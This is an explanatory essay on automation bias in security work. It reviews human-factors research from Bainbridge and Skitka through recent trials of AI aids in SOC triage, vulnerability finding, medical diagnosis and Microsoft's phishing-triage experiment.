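# Automation bias and the reduced human role in security work

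## What automation takes over in security work, and what it leaves to people

Automation bias is relying on an automated aid's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, examined it and related effects mainly among pilots and industrial plant operators. The same effects matter in security work, where software now does much of the looking and people have the smaller job of checking what it reports or stepping in when it fails. A decision aid is software that raises an alert or recommends a verdict but leaves the decision to a person. A recurring concern in this research is that handing over most of a task can make people worse at the part they keep.

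### Three jobs in four stages

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave the field its usual way of dividing a task into four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, deciding what to do, and acting. Software can take over each stage to a different extent, so two automated systems may leave people with quite different work. The choice of stage therefore matters, since automation, they wrote, "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

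A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's networks and systems for attacks. In alert triage, its analysts sort alerts from detection tools into those that need investigation and those they can close. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe a typical alert in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, after two of their researchers worked as analysts in a university's SOC. The analyst looks up a suspicious outside address in threat-intelligence services, searches the central logs for the internal network address that contacted it, works out which device held that address at the time, and traces the device to a person. Analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and a small fraction of it judging whether the intrusion was real. The team built an AI agent that runs these lookups, proposes an interpretation and drafts the report, while the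 analyst still decides and closes the ticket.

Other SOC tools take over more of the work. *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2024) lists automated detection, triage, correlation of related alerts, prioritisation and response, which together cover every stage. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes filters that remove alerts before they reach an analyst's queue, so nobody reviews them. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) sets out a scale, modelled on the one for self-driving cars, that runs from manual work, through tools that advise and tools that wait for approval, to agents that involve analysts only in exceptional cases or hardly at all. As automation increases along that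 scale, people move from checking results to intervening when needed.

At an airport checkpoint, an X-ray machine produces an image of each bag. Traditionally, a screener read the image, decided whether the bag was safe, and cleared it or sent it for a hand search. Recognition software now helps interpret the image by marking shapes or materials that resemble weapons or explosives. Some systems for checked luggage also decide which bags are safe and clear them without anyone seeing the images, leaving people to check the bags that set off an alarm.

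Automation has advanced fastest in code review, the search for vulnerabilities in software before attackers find them. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes a product in which an AI model reads source code, traces how data flows between files, and reports each suspected flaw with its severity, a way to reproduce it and the model's confidence that it is real. The model also drafts a repair. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security*, the customer then inspects the proposed change, and nothing ships without the customer's approval. This leaves a person to approve or reject a case that software has found, interpreted and written up.

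### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

People and tools can make two kinds of error in all three jobs. A miss is a real threat that they judge harmless or don't notice, and a false alarm is a harmless event that they report as a threat. The expected number of each depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are real threats. In security, the base rate is often tiny. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large SOC, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks.

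An invented SOC with that base rate receives 100,000 alerts, of which 10 come from real attacks. Its triage tool escalates 9 of the 10 attacks and, by mistake, 1% of the harmless alerts, so it misses one attack and raises about 1,000 false alarms. An analyst who opens an escalated alert will find a real attack 9 times in 1,009, or slightly less than 1% of the time. If a tenth of the alerts were real, the same tool would escalate 9,000 attacks and 900 harmless alerts, and 91% of its escalations would be genuine.

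So a tool that looks accurate on paper can still send its users almost nothing but false alarms. Ndichu and colleagues credit Axelsson with formalising this as a basic statistical obstacle to alert triage. It also gives analysts an incentive to dismiss alerts unread, since the analyst in the first case could close every escalated alert that way and be right 99% of the time. Setting the tool to escalate less would reduce false alarms but increase missed threats. According to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), first-line triage requires keeping both low at once, and existing automated approaches have not done so reliably.

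### How far this had gone by late 2026

In vulnerability hunting, software can find flaws faster than people can check and fix them. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives partners access to its Mythos model to search critical software for flaws. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. Its dashboard for 2 November listed 37,966 candidate flaws, of which outside reviewers had checked 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck found 217 flaws marked as fixed in the project's public ledger, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months,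 Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that between 8 September and 2 November the total grew by 11,813 findings, while the number marked fixed grew by 15.

Those fix counts are probably too low. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's, points out that the dashboard separately lists 629 flaws that have a patch. It also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. The ledger also omits partners' repairs to their own products. Even by the higher count, about seven in eight of the 5,087 flaws reported to open-source maintainers still had no patch.

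Human review is the slow stage. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". The new service lets maintainers receive reports faster if they accept ones that no person has reviewed. Poireault reports that nearly 5,000 have gone to maintainers who asked for them. The maintainers must then do the checking, which can be unrewarding. The project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones.

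Maintainers will also have less time to fix serious flaws that Anthropic reports. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time before the company publishes such a flaw from 90 days to 30, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic explains that the old norms were designed for repairs at human speed and a low chance of anyone else finding the same bug. It concedes that the shorter deadline, which does not apply to findings that no person has reviewed, may put more pressure on maintainers.

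### Bainbridge's argument

Concern about the work that automation leaves to people is much older than these tools. Bainbridge (1983) developed the argument in *Ironies of Automation* for chemical plants, power stations and flight decks, and most later research tests some part of it.

The designer sees the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. Bainbridge noted that designers also make mistakes, which can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Nobody chose these tasks because people are good at them, and often nobody considered what support the operator would need to do them.

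Most of the remaining work is monitoring. The operator watches the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, takes over or calls someone more experienced. Bainbridge drew on vigilance experiments, published by Mackworth in 1950, showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Plants therefore install automatic alarms, but someone must then notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not ensure attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a computer has the job because it is faster and weighs more factors than a person can, even an attentive operator cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

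Operators need regular practice to keep the skills required to take over from automation. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions. One who has spent years watching may overshoot, and then cannot tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from the clumsy correction. Knowledge fades too, because people easily recall only what they use often, and they build this kind of knowledge only by applying it and seeing what happens. Operators also need a current picture of the process. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who must act at once after hours of automatic running lacks this picture, a condition now known as being out of the loop.

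An operator takes over a plant when something has already gone wrong, and so needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual. But automation has reduced the operator's skill, and the fault adds to the workload, so the human backup is weakest when it is most needed. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely have to step in, may require the most spending on training.

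Some steps in this argument are better supported than others. The paper reports no experiment of its own. Its half-hour limit comes from tasks in which almost nothing happens, whereas a SOC queue has constant activity, nearly all of it harmless. Bainbridge also made an exception for operators who face frequent alarms through the day, because they get plenty of practice at handling them. An analyst who works a long queue by hand gets the same practice, but loses it once software closes the routine alerts. Regularly rehearsing failures on a simulator might also preserve people's skill, even if they do little on an ordinary shift.

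### The version for computer security

Edwards, Poole and Stoll (2007) applied this line of thought to computer security in *Security Automation Considered Harmful?*. They define security automation as any technology that "effectively removes the security decision process from the user". This broad definition covers both a spam filter that adapts to one person's mail and firewall rules that an administrator sets once for a whole company. They have in mind ordinary computer owners who are trying to get something else done, which makes them a harder case than trained analysts.

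Even a system that is nearly always right will sometimes encounter a case it cannot settle. It can then ask the user or carry on as if nothing had failed. Edwards and colleagues give the example of a firewall message that names a music program, a numerical internet address and a port, and asks whether to allow the connection. Most people have no basis for an answer, because the automation has spared them nearly all the earlier decisions from which they might have learned. The cases left to them also tend to be the rare or complicated ones.

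Edwards and colleagues do not reject automation. They offer designers six questions, in brief:

1. How accurate is the system, and do its benefits exceed the risk from its failures?
2. Whose values does it build in, and does it fit the social setting?
3. Does it relieve overload or make the decision simpler?
4. Would something else work at least as well, such as changing the task so that the decision never comes up?
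5. Does it keep people informed about what it is doing?
6. When it fails, do they have a workable way of dealing with the failure?

Overload is often a good reason to automate. An intrusion prevention system inspects network traffic faster than any administrator could, so asking a person to share that work would be pointless. The questions about information and failure raise Bainbridge's problem again. On those questions, the paper relies on examples and earlier work in other fields, and does not measure how much worse a shielded user performs.

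### An opponent, and no feedback

The concern is more serious in security than in the cockpit because an attacker, unlike a failing engine, can study the automation beforehand to find out what it cannot handle. Someone who obtains the same mail filter as the target can rewrite a phishing message until it passes, then send it. Edwards and colleagues had already noted that malware authors were developing stealth techniques that caused trouble for tools built to recognise known signatures. A tool's accuracy on past cases may therefore overstate its accuracy on future ones, since attackers will send more of whatever it gets wrong. Attackers can also exploit the habits of the people who use the tool. Ndichu and colleagues describe overloaded analysts who skim by severity score or suppress whole classes of alert, which leaves blind spots for a sophisticated adversary.

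The other difference is that people in security work often get no feedback on their mistakes. A pilot who mishandles a landing usually knows within seconds. An analyst who closes a real intrusion as harmless sees the ticket disappear, just as it would if the alert had been harmless. A weapon that passes a checkpoint unused leaves no trace there, and a flaw that a reviewer overlooks can stay in the code for years. There are exceptions, such as ransomware, which displays a ransom demand. The software often lacks feedback too. Edwards and colleagues point out that an automated system may be unable to detect its own failure, and that a spam classifier may have no way to learn that it was wrong unless users correct it.

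Analysts find out many times a day that an alert was false, but they usually don't find out when the tool has missed a threat. Someone with years of experience may therefore know very well how often the tool raises false alarms and have almost no idea how often it misses real threats. If Bainbridge was right that working knowledge grows only through use and feedback, practice alone will not teach people to catch misses.

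### Whether the total may improve anyway

Even if every step of Bainbridge's argument holds, it shows only that the human part gets worse. The person and the software together could still do better than the person did before, and for many purposes their combined performance is what counts.

Software that makes a person less effective can still raise the total share of threats caught, but only if it catches enough of them itself. If the software catches a share *p* of threats and the person catches a share *q* of the rest, together they catch *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*. In an invented example, a person working alone catches 70%. If software catches 85% and the person then catches only 20% of the rest, the total rises to 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.88, or 88%. If the software catches 60% and the person only 10% of the rest, the total is 64%, which is worse than the person alone. The formula overstates the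 benefit of automation because it assumes that the person never dismisses a threat the software has caught, and it ignores the harm from false alarms. An opponent who learns the software's weak spots also lowers *p*.

Some evidence suggests that automation speeds up security work. Banstola and colleagues estimate that their agent saved its heaviest users 30–50% of the time they spent on a ticket, although the estimate relies on analysts' own reports of how long manual work takes. In an early update on Glasswing, Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. However, Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions and checking the computer added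 to their work.

Hours saved and patches released are real benefits, but neither measures how many attacks got through. Few studies can measure that. Of the 87 core studies that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed, only a small subset tested a system in production or in the field. Most of the rest used public benchmarks, simulations or limited data.

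## Automation bias: letting the aid's answer replace the search for evidence

To catch a threat that software has missed, a person has to look at evidence other than the software's verdict. People with automation bias skip that step. Mosier and Skitka defined the term in 1996, and *Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes the aid's cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. For example, an analyst with this bias reads the label "benign" on an alert instead of reading the logs, then closes the alert.

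In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five experiments, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error that follow from this shortcut. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, a mail filter lets through an invoice with altered bank details, and the reviewer, seeing no warning, never compares the account number with the one on file. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong advice without checking it or despite contrary evidence. A triage tool might label a large outgoing transfer as a routine backup, and the analyst closes the alert even though the log shows the data went to an unknown address. In security, both kinds of error can lead to missed threats, but only commission errors can also cause false alarms, as when an analyst disconnects a healthy server on a tool's recommendation.

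The analyst who closed the backup alert may never have opened the log, or may have read it and believed the tool anyway. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an article on the ethics of the subject, calls it weak automation bias when people do not consult contrary evidence within easy reach, and strong automation bias when they know of the evidence and still follow the aid. The right remedy depends on which occurred, since putting the log on the analyst's screen helps only if the analyst was not already reading it.

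### What automation bias is not

Algorithmic bias is a systematic skew in the software's output, as when a fraud filter flags customers from one country too often. Automation bias is in the user, who may stop checking even a filter that has no such skew. Confirmation bias is a preference for evidence that fits what one already believes. For example, an analyst who suspects a colleague may read every late login as proof of guilt, with or without software. In automation bias the belief comes from the aid, although confirmation bias may then strengthen it.

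Sensible reliance on an aid can look identical to automation bias from the outside. Almost nobody rechecks a calculator, for example. Reliance is calibrated when people rely on an aid where it is right and check it where it is likely to be wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of whether AI code auditors themselves defer too readily to conventional scanning tools, similarly says that trust should match an aid's actual reliability. Someone whose reliance is well calibrated will still follow wrong advice now and then, since nobody can check everything, so one such mistake is weak evidence of bias.

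### Why the test needs people without the aid

If an aid gets a case wrong and its user gives the same wrong answer, the aid may have misled the user, or both may have erred because the case is hard. Only a comparison with people working without the aid can distinguish these explanations.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The doctors saw an AI assistant's suggestions in some consultations and worked alone in the rest. The assistant still produced hidden suggestions when the doctors worked alone, so the researchers could count how often an unaided doctor reached the same wrong diagnosis as the assistant.

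When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion made the same error in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for unaided doctors. The assistant can account for only the 17-percentage-point difference, and even that could be chance, since a difference at least this large would turn up about 9% of the time if the assistant had no effect. The assistant helped overall, raising the share of consultations in which the doctor's list of up to three diagnoses included the right one from 62.3% to 74.6%. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

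### The founding experiments

In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) gave flight crews in a simulator conflicting signs about which of two engines was more damaged. An electronic checklist pointed to one engine and the traditional instruments to the other. Of the pilots who used the electronic checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those who used a paper one.

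The researchers concluded that crews gather less information when a checklist encourages them to read the aircraft's state from it instead of from the instruments. They suspected that crews who performed the steps from memory also gathered less information. The result is therefore partly about routine, and software is one of several things that can lead people to follow a procedure without much thought.

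In the 1998 experiment, Mosier and colleagues tested pilots who were used to highly computerised cockpits. The pilots made omission errors on 55% of the opportunities the researchers had built into the flights. Every pilot also shut down an engine in response to a false fire warning, even though, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), they said a warning alone was not enough to justify it. When asked afterwards how they had decided, 67% "remembered" supporting signs of fire that had not been there.

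The experiment had no unaided group, so it cannot show how many of the missed events the same pilots would have caught without automation. Shutting down an engine on a fire warning may also be a cautious choice, if an unnecessary shutdown is less dangerous than a real fire, but the false memories are harder to explain as caution.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made the missing comparison in an experiment published in 1999, which Skitka also describes in the NASA report. Eighty students performed a simplified flying task on a computer. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. Across 100 events, the aid was right 88 times, gave no prompt six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students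 with the aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the 6 events that the aid missed | 59% | 97% |
| Responded correctly to the 88 events that the aid got right | 94% | 82% |
| Responded correctly across all 100 events | 89% | 84% |

On average, aided students missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while unaided students missed 0.18. (Skitka's discussion puts the aided group's accuracy at 65%, but the reported average works out to 59%.) Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, and only one student followed none. Skitka gives no matching figure for the unaided students, who never saw the instructions, but the overall scores imply that they handled nearly all of those six events correctly.

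The two groups faced identical events, so the aid must have caused the extra misses. But the aided group did better overall, because its gain on the 88 ordinary events outweighed its loss on the 12 where the aid failed. It is less clear how far this applies to experts, since the participants were students with ten minutes' practice on an unfamiliar task.

In 2004, Alberdi, Povyakalo, Strigini and Ayton found a similar loss among trained specialists. Their participants looked for cancer in mammograms, some with software that marks suspicious areas. Of the cancers the software had not marked, people working without it detected 46% and people working with it detected 21%. The low unaided figure shows that these were hard cases.

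However, if the software marks most cancers, a missing mark is some evidence that the image is healthy, and a reader is right to be a little less suspicious. That reader will still miss more of the cancers that the software failed to mark. Alberdi et al. (2009) later warned that the word "over-reliance" can misdescribe such errors, because several mechanisms may produce them and a remedy aimed at the wrong one may not help.

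### Three proposed causes

Researchers have proposed three reasons why people defer to an aid: it saves effort, they see the machine as an authority, and they treat it as sharing the responsibility. These reasons may well operate together, but the evidence for them is uneven.

The explanation with the most support is that people rely on the aid to save effort. Skitka tested whether people make commission errors because they never look at the contrary evidence or because they look at it and then discount it. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. They chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which differed in the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and in the distance to the nearest airport.

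The students could see both readings without having to search for them, and the preference for the computer disappeared. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01. Most students followed whichever source was more reliable. Similar stories about a car and a nuclear plant also gave averages near zero. This suggests that the students in the flying task obeyed wrong instructions mainly because they did not check the gauges. However, a written story with stated reliabilities differs greatly from a cockpit, and people under time pressure might still discount a gauge they had read.

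Commission errors may also come from a preference for action. In the car and nuclear plant stories, when one source recommended acting and the other implied leaving things alone, students leaned towards acting, whether the recommendation came from the computer or the gauges. Cockpit aids usually recommend doing something, so some of what looks like deference to a machine may be this preference.

Later research also links deference to the effort of checking. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites evidence that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to confirm independently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias. One result from the flying task fits this explanation less well. Aided students found the work just as difficult as unaided students did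 and tracked the target no better, so if they saved effort by not watching the gauges, they did not visibly use it elsewhere.

**Crediting the machine with authority.** People may defer because they think the machine knows better. Skitka found that students who believed the aid made them more accurate also made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.59 for commission errors. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 a perfect one.) But on average the students underrated the aid, estimating that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. The false memories of the pilots in the 1998 study are perhaps better evidence that people defer to the machine's authority, since believing the warning seems to have changed what the pilots thought they had seen.

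People often work less hard in a group than alone (social loafing), and they may treat an aid as another member of the group. The strongest correlation in Skitka's experiment, 0.66, was between commission errors and students' agreement that the aid had let them offload responsibility. But students answered that question after the session, so they may have been describing what they did rather than why they did it.

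Skitka also compared 48 students who worked alone with 48 pairs in which both members had to monitor the system. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the individuals. Social loafing could explain this, but so could both members taking the same shortcut for their own reasons. Experiments that hold people accountable for their decisions test for social loafing more directly.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this research, concludes that attention plays a central role in automation bias, which it finds in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams. The role of attention is compatible with all three causes, since people may stop paying attention to the evidence because checking is tiresome, because they trust the aid, or because they think checking is no longer their job.

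### Whether the effect holds for modern AI

The early aids gave short warnings and instructions. A language model can explain its recommendation and answer questions about it, which might help people catch its mistakes or make those mistakes more convincing. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed studies of people working with AI in fields such as healthcare, law and public administration. Explanations made users more accepting of the systems, but often did not improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Romeo and Conti concluded that users' own effort to verify the advice helped more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds evidence of automation bias with AI, including in medical diagnosis, and finds that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable.

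Some of the largest effects come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

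Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The drop overstates the harm of wrong advice because it compares wrong suggestions with right ones. A radiologist with no suggestion would presumably score between the two. Real products may also make errors that are easier or harder to spot than those the researchers invented.

The same limitation affects *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial of ChatGPT with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the physicians got the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

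Physicians given the original advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the altered advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial shows that trained physicians did worse when the advice contained errors than when it was good. Its abstract attributes this to automation bias, but the trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show that the physicians would have done better on their own. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that, in a later trial with 72 physicians, showing them cues about the advice's accuracy raised scores.

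*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that did include a comparison with unaided performance. Correct AI advice helped greatly, while incorrect advice pushed accuracy below what the professionals achieved without AI. Together with the suggestive result from Cusacovich and colleagues, this makes it likely that the effect in the founding experiments carries over to modern AI. It is still unknown whether fluent language strengthens the effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern, but none of the studies it identified tested it directly.

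People also make the opposite mistake of using an aid too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned physicians to use their usual resources with or without a language model. There were 50 physicians, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, and the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points above the unaided group, so the physicians who had it evidently failed to use much of what it could have given them.

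*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found the same tendency outside medicine. Members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. These results suggest that people do not generally accept AI advice uncritically. However, the experiment measured only commission errors, so it cannot show how often people overlook a problem because an AI did not mention it.

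### An aid that is right 99% of the time

Suppose an aid is right in 99% of cases and its human reviewer always agrees with it. Whether the reviewer is biased depends on which cases make up the other 1%.

Following an aid despite contrary evidence, which fits the description of strong automation bias, can be the better choice when the aid is much more accurate than the reviewer. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 emails in a queue are phishing. A reviewer who judges 90% of both phishing and legitimate emails correctly misses 10 phishing emails and raises 990 false alarms. An aid that errs on 1% of each misses one phishing email and raises 99 false alarms, so a reviewer who always agrees with it does far better than they would alone. If the aid and the reviewer make their mistakes independently, the aid is right in 11 of every 12 disagreements, so agreeing with it is usually right even when the reviewer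 has read an email and found it suspicious.

Suppose a different aid marks every email as harmless. It too is right 99% of the time, because 99% of the emails are harmless. A reviewer who always agrees with it lets through all 100 phishing emails, 90 of which the same person would have caught alone. Working alone, the reviewer would also have raised 990 false alarms, or 11 for each phishing email caught, which is worthwhile if a successful attack does more damage than 11 needless investigations.

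The two reviewers behave identically, and their aids have the same overall accuracy. Only a comparison with unaided work shows that one reviewer gains from agreeing with the aid and the other loses. Even the better aid does some harm, because its user misses a phishing email that they would probably have spotted alone. Skitka's students similarly gave more correct responses in total but failed more often on the events that the aid got wrong.

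A reviewer who always agrees with the aid adds nothing to its accuracy, so an organisation that counts this person as a second safeguard has only one. An August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, as reported by Medical Economics, makes a stronger claim: where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms people and AI working together. This is most plausible when the reviewer has only the information the aid has. A reviewer who can telephone the supposed sender of an invoice can get better evidence than the email itself provides, but loses that advantage by approving the aid's verdict without calling.

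## Security analysts working with an AI's verdicts

Most of the experiments described so far involved pilots, students or doctors. The most direct evidence about security staff comes from a Microsoft trial in which professional analysts sorted reported emails with and without an AI agent. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, found large gains in speed and accuracy. But analysts who saw the agent's verdicts were far more likely to miss phishing emails it had wrongly labelled safe. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent.

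### How the trial worked

Employees report suspicious emails to their company's security team, and most of these emails are harmless. Each of the 167 analysts in the trial received 25 emails reported by Microsoft staff. For each email, they could open a screenshot, the source text, a list of links, pictures of the pages behind those links, and cleaned copies of any attachments. They then chose "malicious" or "not malicious" and could not go back. Their pay depended on speed and accuracy, and they earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one.

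Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. The 52 analysts in the control group saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI. The 56 in the aware group saw the AI agent's verdict on each email and could read a short explanation of it. Their queue began with the emails the agent had classified as malicious. The 59 in the blind group saw the emails in the same order as the aware group but did not know that an AI had sorted them. Comparing the blind and aware groups separates the benefit of a well-sorted queue from the benefit of seeing the agent's verdicts.

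The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails from which Bono drew the queues, so Bono planted some. In each queue, one malicious email carried a false "not malicious" verdict, with a generic explanation that fitted its content, and one harmless email carried a false "malicious" verdict. The other 23 verdicts were right. The agent therefore appeared to have flagged four of the five malicious emails (80% recall) and to have been right in four of its five "malicious" verdicts (80% precision). According to Bono, both figures are close to Microsoft's own measurements on large samples. Bono told the aware group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

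### Where the gains came from

With the agent, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 77%, from 0.53 to 0.93. Both results assume that the agent makes no mistakes. It made none on the original 93 emails, but only 11 of those were malicious, so this is limited evidence of its accuracy. An agent that catches about three-quarters of malicious emails would still catch all 11 about one time in 20.

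With precision and recall of 80%, the gain in F1 falls to 48%. If the share of malicious emails also rises from the original 12% to 20%, analysts find 3.1 times as many threats per minute.

The figures also apply only if analysts review just the emails the agent flags. This is how Microsoft's product works: it closes emails it classifies as safe before an analyst sees them. In the trial, the aware group reviewed those emails too, and Bono later calculated the results as if they had not. About 83% of the productivity gain came from skipping these emails, and only 17% from analysts seeing the verdicts and explanations. Over the whole queue, aware analysts were 11% faster than controls, a difference that could easily be chance.

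The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports more modest gains from another company's product, Dropzone AI. Analysts using it in simulated investigations finished 45–61% faster and were 22–29% more accurate. But average accuracy can rise, as it did for Skitka's students, even if people do worse on the cases the AI gets wrong. Bono's planted mistakes let us check those cases separately.

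### Why "safe" verdicts swayed analysts more

The control group never saw the agent's verdicts, but Bono could count how often its members reached the same answer on their own.

| The email was | The agent called it | Aware analysts who gave the same answer | Controls who gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless | Safe | 86% | 65% |
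| Malicious | Safe (wrong) | 46% | 17% |

When the agent wrongly called a malicious email safe, 46% of analysts who saw its verdict missed the threat, compared with 17% of controls. A wrong "malicious" verdict made no statistically significant difference. The pattern was similar when the agent was right. Seeing a "safe" verdict raised agreement by 21 or 29 percentage points, while seeing a "malicious" verdict raised it by only 6.

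The aware analysts had some reason to treat the two verdicts differently, since Bono had told them that "safe" was right more often. A fifth of the emails in the queue were malicious, but only a twentieth of those marked safe were, so some extra trust was reasonable even though it led to more misses. The extra trust also reduced false alarms. Aware analysts flagged 14% of the harmless emails that the agent had marked safe, while controls flagged 35%.

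The scoring also rewarded agreement. Accepting all 20 "safe" verdicts would have earned 19 points, while the reported rates imply about 18.5 for the average aware analyst and 15.7 for the average control. But accepting every "malicious" verdict would have been rewarded too, and those verdicts raised agreement much less, so the scoring cannot be the whole explanation.

Attention probably matters as well. The explanation for a "malicious" verdict might point to a suspicious link or domain for the analyst to check, while a "safe" verdict gave no such starting point. Aware analysts spent 53% longer than controls on malicious emails and somewhat less time on harmless ones, although the difference for harmless emails could be chance. Their extra misses resemble the omission errors in the 2004 mammogram study by Alberdi and colleagues.

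The order of the queue may have contributed, because the emails marked safe came last, when analysts may have been tired or in a hurry. The blind group saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts, so its miss rate could show how much the order mattered, but Bono's breakdown by verdict covers only the aware and control groups.

Each analyst saw only one planted mistake of each kind. That was enough to show that wrong "safe" verdicts cause misses, since chance alone would produce so large a difference about one time in a thousand. But one mistake per analyst was too few to show that wrong "malicious" verdicts are harmless. A rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that such a verdict could have changed the false alarm rate by anything from a 13-percentage-point drop to a 25-point rise.

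### Whether people should review the "safe" emails

Bono concludes that people should not review the emails the agent labels safe, because "analysts are likely to agree with the agent anyway". Yet 54% of aware analysts overruled the agent when it had wrongly labeled a malicious email safe. The case for skipping these emails therefore depends on how much work it takes to catch the extra threats.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 reported emails, of which 200 are malicious, and its agent has precision and recall of 80%. The agent flags 200 emails, and 160 of those are malicious. It passes the other 800 as safe, but 40 of them are malicious. The trial did not test this case, but its reported rates allow an estimate.

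If nobody reviews the 800 emails, all 40 threats get through. Reviewers who can see the agent's verdicts would catch about 22 of them, and reviewers as alert as the control group would catch about 33. Reviewers who see the verdicts would also wrongly flag about 106 of the 760 harmless emails.

The hours are harder to estimate because the units in Bono's table of times look wrong. It lists aware analysts' times, supposedly in seconds per email, as 2.8 for malicious emails, 1.8 for harmless ones and 50.5 for the full set, but an average over all emails would have to fall between 1.8 and 2.8. The figures are consistent if they are in minutes and 50.5 is the time for the whole queue, since five malicious emails at 2.8 minutes each and 20 harmless ones at 1.8 take 50 minutes. In that case, reviewing the 800 emails would take about 25 hours.

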